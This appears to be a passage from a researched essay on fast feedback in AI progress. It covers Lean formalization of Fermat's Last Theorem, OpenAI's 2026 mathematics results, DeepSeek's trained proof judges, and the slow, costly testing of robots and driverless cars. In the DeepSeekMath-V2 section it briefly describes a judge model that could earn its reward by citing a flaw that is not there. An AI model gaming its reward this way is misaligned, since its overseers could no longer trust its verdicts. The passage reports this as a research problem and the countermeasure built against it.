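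People do this check in Prove2Me, which is designed to keep it manageable. Before a project opens, a person has to confirm the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas, while agents can add other lemmas freely. The person doesn't need to know Lean, because an AI agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics for the person to compare with the original. If the agent makes a mistake in the translation, the person can still approve a wrong statement.

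Lean also doesn't check whether a proof teaches mathematicians anything. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's first proof and ran the comparison tool on it himself, and the proof passed. But in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was correct, and as far as he can tell, the formalization follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

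Buzzard is also excited about it because, if AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they should soon be able to check new research as mathematicians produce it. They could also expose gaps in published work, including papers that rely on results supposedly "known to the experts" but without a written proof. He expects this to make refereeing much less painful.

The first proof is difficult for people to read or maintain. Claude's assessment lists missing comments, machine-generated names and over 900 files that exceed Mathlib's length limit. When Anthropic updated the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Lean accepts the proof as correct but gives agents no feedback on readability or generality. The proof is still unsuitable for the library it builds on, much like the software patches in METR's study that passed their tests but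 would not have satisfied maintainers.

Buzzard therefore still has work to do on his own project. He promised his funders that he would add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to produce such a document, and Anthropic's agents formalized the proof from the 1990s, not the modern one.

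## OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics: how much came from the model itself

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem received feedback from Lean, which checked the files they submitted. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results that an unreleased model had apparently found without such feedback. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can include a main result, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If a model can settle open problems largely on its own, live feedback from a proof checker is not essential in mathematics, though the model's skill may still come from feedback during training.

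### What the model did

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, a high-compute version of the company's chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The second Fermat run used about 2 billion output tokens, at least a hundred times as many, to formalize a theorem that Wiles had already proved.

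OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A month earlier, the company had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to a Scientific American article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

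One of the most important October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that every one of these real parts is 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none is greater than 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). Before this, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region that narrows to nothing. (A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.) The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which suggests that knowledge of the literature mattered a great deal.

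However, the zeta result is a poor example of what can be done in three hours. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than average.

### How many problems, and how many checked proofs

The model attempted about 4,000 problems. The next table combines that figure with the percentages Leech and colleagues calculated four days after the release.

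| | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Families of results published | 372 | 9% |
| Problems fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 6% |
| Families with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 4% |

Most of the published partial results settle special cases. The three-hour average excludes failed attempts. If those took as much computing as the successful ones, the project used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each family it published.

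The model, its reviewers or both must have separated the 372 published families from the other 3,600 or so attempts. Suppose the model had written a confident proof for every problem and 6% of the proofs were right. If a reviewer accepted every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones, only 76% of the accepted proofs would be correct. For the published collection to be much more accurate than that, the model must have reported failure on many problems, or the reviewing must have been very strict. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot determine how the others were produced.

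OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error, which invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. That makes 17 problems in 722 manuscripts, but nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in four days.

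Errors can also spread, because some papers rely on others in the same release. One 62-page paper presents a proof that no single algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, and no one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

A complete Lean proof largely removes this worry, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one. The zeta result is comparatively safe here because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs as it obtains them. Until then, readers have to rely on the manuscripts. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), notes the warning in the release's documentation that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".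 Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, describe the manuscripts as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations, and have invited other mathematicians to help rewrite them.

### Proving theorems without a checker at each step

More than half of the October families still had no complete Lean proof four days after the release. The model must have reached those results without writing the whole proof in Lean and correcting it until the checker accepted it, since that method would have left a finished Lean proof. The proofs also came before the Lean versions in August, when OpenAI published ten mathematical advances by GPT-6 Astra and the model converted its proofs into Lean, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

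The types of results also make it unlikely that they came from trial and error with an automatic scorer. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples. One of these disproves Borsuk's conjecture in nine dimensions, which says that any shape can be divided into ten pieces that each have a smaller diameter than the whole. A program like AlphaEvolve can search for a counterexample like this if someone supplies a suitable score. Most of the other results prove or disprove a general statement by argument, and an unfinished argument has no obvious score for a search to improve.

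Evidence from another company's model suggests that the ability does not depend on a special feature of OpenAI's harness. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help. eWeek cautions that a fair comparison would require testing both models publicly under the same conditions.

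These results are strong evidence against the claim that a fixed model needs an outside verdict on each step of a proof, but they do not rule out feedback. A single agent may run programs to test examples or check part of a proof in Lean, and three hours of computing is enough time for it to reread its work and start again. The system can also make several attempts in parallel from a single prompt and pick the best. Only a run without tools or extra attempts would show how much any of this helped.

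Publishing 372 families out of 4,000 attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is, but the selection happened after the proofs were written, so it did not help the model write them.

### What is known about the model's training

OpenAI describes the system only as "an internal frontier model" and does not explain in its announcement how it trained the model, including how much reinforcement learning it used and whether Lean supplied any of the rewards. It also does not report how well the pretrained model could prove theorems beforehand. DeepSeek published a before-and-after comparison for R1-Zero, so that model is better evidence of the effect of training, even though it is much weaker.

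In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI system wrote proofs of gold-medal standard for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, the researcher who announced the result (not the Wei who proposed verifier's law), credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing when the system answers. He added that multi-page proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. OpenAI may have trained the 2026 model in a similar way, but that is a guess based on its work 15 months earlier.

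### Training a model to judge written proofs

Later in 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model to judge the kind of written proof the company had left out of R1's training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with about 17,500 competition problems that require a proof. An existing DeepSeek model attempted them, and human experts graded a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

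The judge learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique of each proof, followed by a grade. If the expert's grade was *s* and the judge's was *s*′, the judge's reward was

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

as long as it kept to the required format. A judge that gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had marked 1 would therefore earn 0.5.

A judge can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct grade of 0 and justifying it with a mistake that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to assess whether the faults listed in the critiques were real and justified the grade, and included its assessment in the first judge's reward. The second judge's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before.

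The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the judge supplying the reward. The model also had to assess its own proof. The proof's grade counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment could earn the full 1. A fatally flawed proof earned up to 0.24 if the model correctly described the flaw, and nothing if the model rated the proof as perfect. This gave the model an incentive to look for its own mistakes before submitting a proof, a habit that would be very useful to a single agent working for three hours without a checker.

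As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the judge needed harder examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues had the judge write many independent critiques of each new proof, then checked the reported faults with further critiques. Agreement among the critiques determined the grade. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human experts completely.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These results needed a large search as well as training. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

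Judging research is harder. Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) presents Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. The company tested it on 700 problems from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human experts examined about 200 of the answers that had passed Aletheia's own checks and found fundamental errors in roughly two thirds. If the October manuscripts hold up much better, models have become far better at proving theorems, their judges have become far stricter, or probably both.

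The second version of the claim is that training against verifiers produced much of the ability in the weights. Trained judges matter to this version because they can judge work that Lean cannot check. The October results are compatible with it but do not support it, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such judges' verdicts played a large part.

They also complicate the claim that mathematics advanced first because it is verifiable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues along those lines in remarks that eWeek summarises. He says mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice problems, whereas cancer research and military strategy do not. Written proofs fit this argument fairly well because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so their grades make consistent training data. But a language model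 judges the proofs, and it can follow them only because pretraining taught it a lot of mathematics. How verifiable a task is therefore depends partly on how capable models already are.

### Better pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, measured on its own code, in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, its loss on that token is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. Perplexity expresses the average loss as a number of equally likely choices, so an average loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, and 2 bits is a perplexity of 4.

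The research group METR used these data in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss", published the same month, to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing, would suggest that the decline should slow.

This acceleration could explain the October results without a verifier, since pretraining doesn't use one. A model that predicts text much better may have learned more of the mathematics behind it and may make fewer mistakes in a long argument. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as the results appeared some months after the acceleration began. But the link is indirect, because loss on code doesn't measure skill at proving theorems, and OpenAI did not identify the pretrained model behind the results when it announced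 them.

Even if better pretraining was the main change, reinforcement learning could have amplified it. R1-Zero was trained on groups of 16 attempts at each problem, and it learned nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. With groups of that size, raising the chance of success on a hard problem from 1% to 5% cuts the share of groups that fail completely from 85% to 44%, so the model learns from the problem far more often. In that case, each stage makes the other more effective, so the final ability can't be divided cleanly into a percentage from each.

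The acceleration matters to the second version of the claim because it means nobody can assume that a recent model's mathematical skill came mainly from verifiers. OpenAI could help settle this by giving the pretrained model behind the October results many attempts at the same problems. If that model occasionally produced the proofs, later training mostly made them more likely. If it produced none in thousands of attempts, later training probably contributed something more.

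The strongest version of the claim, that pretraining is now the main source of progress, needs a different test. Pretraining covers all kinds of text, so if the claim is right, models should also be improving quickly in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Loss measured on code does not show whether they are.

However, better pretraining may also come partly from fast feedback. Loss is an automatic score of the kind Karpathy's autoresearch agent used to improve a training program. OpenAI's post raises the possibility that AI will bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. A model could then learn mathematics from text that no verifier has checked, using a training method that AI agents found by testing one change after another.

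## Why a trial costs more on a robot than on a computer

In the coding and mathematics cases, a computer could make an attempt, check it and start again without human help. A robot has to make its attempts in the physical world. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns input from its cameras and other sensors into movements. Developers can copy a policy as easily as any other software, but to test how well it works they normally need a robot, real objects and a person to set them up.

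### One unit test and one plug

The leap-year test described earlier takes a fraction of a second. A robot arm's attempt to pick up a plug and push it into a socket might take two minutes, including the time to put everything back. A faster computer would shorten the test but would barely help the robot, which spends most of the two minutes moving its arm.

The harness resets the test by restoring the original files. After the robot's attempt, someone has to pull out the plug, or pick it up off the floor, and put it back within reach. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) describes tests of robot policies in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, a fixed number called a random seed recreates the same starting scene every time, but in the real world a person resets and rearranges the scene before each run.

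Checking whether a robot has inserted a plug is fairly easy because a circuit in the socket can detect contact, though a plug that is only halfway in might also pass. There is no equivalent circuit for a well-folded shirt or a clean kitchen, so a person has to judge the result or train a model to judge it.

A developer can start a thousand identical containers in minutes, but a thousand robots cost far more than one and vary in how they were manufactured. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues note in *RoboArena* (2025) that these differences are one of the obstacles to fair testing.

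A program that passes a test will normally pass it again, so one run is enough to check it on that input. A robot that inserts a plug once may fail the next time because the plug has slipped a millimetre in its grip, so the developer needs many trials to estimate how often the policy works.

A failed insertion can also bend the pins or damage the robot, whereas a failed unit test breaks nothing. Before Atreya and colleagues let a new policy run on other laboratories' robots, a trained person tries it in a few scenes, ready to intervene. In their acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for helping to repair a robot station during development.

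Robots also need people to repair them. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, point out that a robot has hundreds of moving parts and that one failure can stop the whole machine. If a robot has 300 parts and each works 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once only 74% of the time. A replacement motor may take two weeks to arrive. Even when the robot works, Selvaraj and Kuosmanen say it takes days or weeks to get results for a new version of a policy on real robots, because someone has to run each attempt and reset the scene afterwards. They are building a fleet of robots for other developers to use remotely, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the delay.

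R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during its training. At two minutes each, these would take one robot 20 years without a break. A thousand robots could finish in just over a week if none broke down and there were enough people to reset them. These figures compare speed and don't predict how long a robot would need to train, because a single skill such as inserting a plug should need far fewer attempts than R1-Zero's broad training.

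Selvaraj and Kuosmanen also argue that robotics lacks a second kind of feedback, in which better models help build their successors, as coding models do. In their view, a better robot model only moves objects around. This is less true now that general language models lead the rankings in robot control, because the same models can write training code. However, a person still has to pick up anything the robot drops during a trial, such as a plug.

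### How many successes are enough?

A policy that fails 1% of the time succeeds *n* times in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less often than that, a developer needs a run of successes so long that a policy with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The robot therefore needs 299 successes in a row, which takes about 10 hours at two minutes per trial. Reducing the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten makes the test ten times longer.

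| Failure rate to rule out | Successes in a row | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours, or six weeks without a break |

A policy that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The developer can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs 473 trials.

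After any change to the policy, the count must restart from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different policy. Software developers must also rerun their tests after a change, but 299 one-second tests take five minutes on one computer, or a few seconds if split across many. A robotics team that revises its policy ten times, and wants the same assurance each time, needs 100 hours of trials.

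Reinforcement learning doesn't need this much certainty about each version, because every attempt shifts the weights only slightly and lucky or unlucky outcomes tend to average out. Developers need more certainty to tell whether the training helped, and that requires many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, or 24 hours of robot time in total. AlphaEvolve could distinguish two circle packings whose scores differed only in the third decimal place, and it did this for thousands of programs. A similar search over robot policies would need about a day of robot time for every comparison as close as 60% against 70%.

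Robotics papers usually rely on much smaller samples. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) notes that researchers commonly judge a policy on fewer than 50 runs. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials establish only that a policy's success rate is above 83.2%. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way, and *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. The gap is almost 19 percentage points, yet there is an 11% chance that the second policy is better. Some of the progress that robotics papers report is therefore probably due to chance.

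Researchers can save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear. *Physical AI* describes a method that does this and needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, reports that simulated trials can replace up to a quarter of the real ones, but none if the results in simulation don't track those on the robot.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and representative. If all 299 trials use the same socket under the same lights, the policy may still fail with a different socket or different lighting.

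### Comparing policies in different laboratories

Any laboratory can download SWE-bench's containers and give its agent exactly the same task as everyone else, but nobody can distribute a physical kitchen that way. Recordings of robots at work are a poor substitute. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, a blog post by a robotics researcher, explains that each movement affects what happens next, so small errors add up and a good policy has to recover from them. Researchers can check a policy's next movement against a recording, but they can't tell from that whether the robot would eventually have completed a task such as inserting a plug.

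Some benchmarks come with detailed instructions for rebuilding a scene. Others give researchers remote access to robots in one place, or bring them together for a competition. Atreya and colleagues point out that these approaches usually cover only a few tasks and scenes. Matching another laboratory's layout, lighting and camera angles is extremely hard, even for a handful of tasks.

RoboArena lets the scene vary from one comparison to the next and requires only that both policies in a comparison face the same scene. An evaluator at one of seven universities asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs one policy, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy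 and explains the choice. All the universities use the same type of robot arm with a two-finger gripper.

A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking gives each policy an ability score θ and assumes that policy A beats policy B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

Two equal policies each win half the time, and a policy with a one-point advantage wins 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended this formula to account for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are especially good at some kinds of task.

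RoboArena compared seven policies in 612 pairings. To produce a reliable reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. At two minutes each, these would take 143 hours of robot time. Rankings based on the pairings were closer to the reference ranking than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and 100 pairings were enough for a good ranking. However, the comparison favoured RoboArena because its pairings and the reference ranking used the same tasks and scenes, while the conventional test used different ones.

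Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that the system works with only one type of robot so far and makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle. The policies run on remote servers, and the delay could affect fast movements. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises RoboArena for publishing no confidence intervals. The ranking also shows which policy is better, but not whether it would insert a plug 99 times out of 100.

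RoboArena spreads the human labour among evaluators without reducing it much. Evaluators earn a credit for each pairing they run, which goes towards a test of their own policy on someone else's robot. A person still has to set up each scene, watch both attempts and judge them. That judgement is also part of the method's value, because evaluators often gave two attempts the same score but preferred the quicker or more confident one.

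### What faster learning would leave unsolved

Even if robots could learn as quickly as coding agents, their bodies would limit what they could do. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists the technical obstacles to a general-purpose robot worker, beginning with a warning about demonstration videos. A company may have chosen the one success in 100 attempts, arranged the scene to avoid difficulties, or edited the video to make the robot look faster. A robot that succeeds one time in twenty will probably produce a good take in 50 attempts.

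Hands are high on Newman's list. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can move in as many as 27 independent ways, but he writes that no robot hand comes close to a human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Brooks, a roboticist whose robots have worked in factories around the world, traces the difficulty of manipulating objects back to Heinrich Ernst's work in 1961.

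The gap may be narrowing, though. A robotics blog that Newman cites describes some new hands as roughly equal to human ones in dexterity and sensing, but not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture. Many useful jobs don't need such a hand anyway. The evaluators in RoboArena wrote hundreds of instructions for a robot with two fingers. About 5 million industrial robots already do repetitive work, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Hands are therefore a much greater obstacle to building a robot that can do everything than to building one that does a particular job well.

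Every practice attempt wears down a robot's touch sensors. Newman writes that companies have fitted thousands of these tiny sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that nobody has made them durable enough for heavy use. A replacement may give slightly different readings, which could change how the policy behaves and force the developer to retest it.

Newman's list also covers understanding crowded scenes, planning a task, reacting to surprises and knowing how a particular household likes things done. His case is weaker here because these are largely software problems, and software is improving quickly. Rachman and colleagues call the ability of general-purpose AI models to run robots astonishing. Newman acknowledges great progress in reasoning and planning but expects the physical world to add difficulties.

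The price of robots is becoming less of an obstacle. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes the most common research robots as spectacularly cheap compared with those of two or three years earlier. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026. Cheaper robots let a laboratory run more trials at once, but more robots also need more people to reset and repair them.

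A robot's working speed determines how much work it can do and how many attempts it can make in a day. Better control can remove hesitation and wasted movements, but it can't make a motor exceed its limits. Moving faster is also more dangerous, because a moving arm's energy increases with the square of its speed, so an arm moving twice as fast hits things with four times the energy.

The Deccan Herald reports that safety rules generally require people to keep away from industrial robots. That is impractical for a robot that helps someone out of bed. Brooks told the newspaper that he wouldn't go within 3 feet of a humanoid, because its powerful machinery makes it dangerous if it loses its balance. Giving the robot wheels avoids part of this problem. Newman notes that wheeled robots are less likely to fall and can carry more weight, but can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

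Robots that work near people also have to be extremely reliable. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Reducing that to one mistake a day requires a success rate of 99.99%. A robot in regular use could make the roughly 30,000 error-free movements needed to demonstrate that rate in three days, but someone would have to check every movement, and a test in one building would reveal little about the robot's reliability in others.

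Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports Brooks's rule of thumb that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady work after its first laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each additional nine of reliability. The rule is based on an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a measured trend. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. Rachman and colleagues quote him as expecting robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years, though three years earlier he would have said probably not in his lifetime.

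### Driverless cars and rare failures

Training a driverless car avoids some of the costs of training a robot to handle a plug. Nobody has to reset the street after a journey, because the next one can start where the last one ended, and paying passengers cover part of the cost. But the most important failures are so rare that measuring how often they happen takes years, even with a large fleet.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula used for the plug to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a fatality rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To have an 80% chance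 of detecting a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for an unbroken run of successes. It makes little difference to the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the normal approximation to work reasonably well.

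Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore barely establish that Waymo's cars are less deadly than the average driver. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

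The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, while its cars had about 183, which is 82% fewer. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo has driven well over that distance, and the reduction it reports is about four times as large.

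The calculation depends on what Waymo compares its cars with. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human figures in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, so the comparison can't establish how safely its cars drive on them.

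California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. The cars in the construction closure hit nothing and injured nobody, so injury and airbag statistics would not include the incident, and Waymo could have an excellent crash record despite a fault that might kill a road worker.

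*California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the department had already imposed a restriction, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, after similar incidents on 18 May. A coding agent can rerun a failing test seconds after changing the code, but here it became clear only in November, from driving in traffic, that the problem remained. If cars with the fault entered a closure once in every million freeway miles, Waymo would have to drive about 3 million miles without entering one to show with 95% confidence that a fix had reduced the rate. Any relevant change to the software would restart the count. Waymo can stage construction closures on a private course or in simulation much more often than its cars meet them on the road, but its engineers first have to think of the situations that might confuse the cars.

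## Simulation: practising in a copy of the physical world

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move and collide, so that a policy can practise without a robot. It stores the position and speed of every object and joint. At each step, often less than a hundredth of a second, it takes the policy's command, calculates the forces and updates the positions. For a task such as inserting a plug, a developer can run thousands of attempts at once and reset each one by overwriting the stored positions. The program can check for success with one comparison of the plug's and socket's positions, and collisions damage nothing.

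Stanford's course notes *11. Sim2Real Robot Learning* distinguish the simulator from the framework around it. MuJoCo, for instance, only calculates physics, while a framework such as IsaacLab adds resets, rewards and the code that runs many copies of the simulation in parallel. Together, the simulator and framework give a robot policy roughly what a container and a test suite give a coding agent.

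The physics is only approximately right, however. If *x* is the state of the scene, *u* the robot's command and *e* a list of properties such as mass and friction, the simulator calculates the next state as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*_sim(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *e*).

In the real world, the next state follows a different function, *f*_real, which nobody can write down exactly. A policy trained in simulation may therefore perform worse in the real world, and this drop in performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

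### Varying the physics, and why walking came first

The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, changing the simulator's properties from one attempt to the next. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose ankle has lost 0.2 millimetres of material after 1,200 hours of use. No simulation contains that exact ankle, but a policy trained with varying friction and mass has learned not to depend on any particular value of either, so the worn ankle is just one more variation.

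In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) varied the mass of the object their robot handled from 20 to 200 grams. They also varied friction, the delay before the motors responded and the camera positions, and used 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures. Varying these properties works best around a good estimate, so they first measured their robot arm and adjusted the simulated friction and delay until the simulated arm moved like the real one. This cut the typical error in the joint angles from about 7 degrees to under 2. Training with realistic friction from the start often failed because the arm explored too little, so they began without joint friction and added it gradually once the policy was succeeding.

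Walking has transferred well from simulation. Lee (2026) recounts in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robotics company Figure generated years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, and that its real robot then walked without any adjustments. Course slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common method. A teacher policy trains with information only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction of the ground. A student policy learns to imitate the teacher using only the recent history of its joint angles and its body's motion, which a real robot can measure. A slipping foot shows up in that history, so the student can adapt to the ground's friction without measuring it.

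Skills for handling objects transfer less well from simulation to real robots than walking does. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, says that simulation is very effective at training robots to control their own parts but less effective at teaching them to interact with the world. A walking robot mainly has to control its own body, which its makers have measured, and it can often correct a misplaced step with the next one. A robot inserting a plug may never have held that plug before. If the plug is a millimetre out of line, it may jam, depending on friction and slight bending at the edges, which simulators only approximate.

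### OmniReset: starting from the middle of a task

OmniReset, a system by Yin and colleagues, learns without demonstrations to do tasks such as screwing a leg into a table. A policy that starts with random movements will almost never pick up the leg, line it up and screw it in, so it has no success to learn from. R1-Zero had the same problem when all 16 of its attempts at a question failed. Running more simulators helps little if every attempt starts the same way and explores the same few situations.

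In a simulator, an attempt can begin with the robot and objects in any position. A user of OmniReset specifies which object to move, where it should end up and what area the robot may use. The software calculates 1,000 ways to grip the object. It also places the object at its goal and gives it small random pushes, which produces starting positions such as a peg halfway out of its hole.

OmniReset then generates four kinds of starting state. In the first, the object lies on the table and the gripper is elsewhere. In the second, the object lies on the table and the gripper is touching or almost touching it. In the third, the gripper holds the object in mid-air. In the fourth, the object is at or near its goal, with the gripper around it. The software discards physically impossible states and starts each attempt from one of the rest, chosen at random.

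All tasks share one reward. The policy earns 1 for success and up to 0.1 each for bringing the gripper close to the object and the object close to its goal, and it loses points for jerky or unsafe movements. It first learns to succeed from near the goal, where a small movement may complete the task, and later from further and further away. Nobody programs this order or how the policy does the task. In the drawer task, the policy flipped the drawer over and pushed it into its cabinet, without ever learning a firm grasp.

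Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset in simulation with three methods that each received 100 successful demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the object always started within the same 2-centimetre square, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40-by-30-centimetre area. OmniReset had high success rates on all six tasks in the larger area.

Its policies read the exact position of every object from the simulator, but a real robot must use cameras. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts with camera images, trained a second policy to reproduce the movements using the images, and ran it on a real arm without further training. For comparison, they trained another policy to imitate 100 demonstrations recorded on the real robot.

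| Success rate | Peg in hole | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with exact positions, in simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera policy, in simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Camera policy, on the real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Camera policy, on the real robot, first try only | 22% | 44% | 6% |
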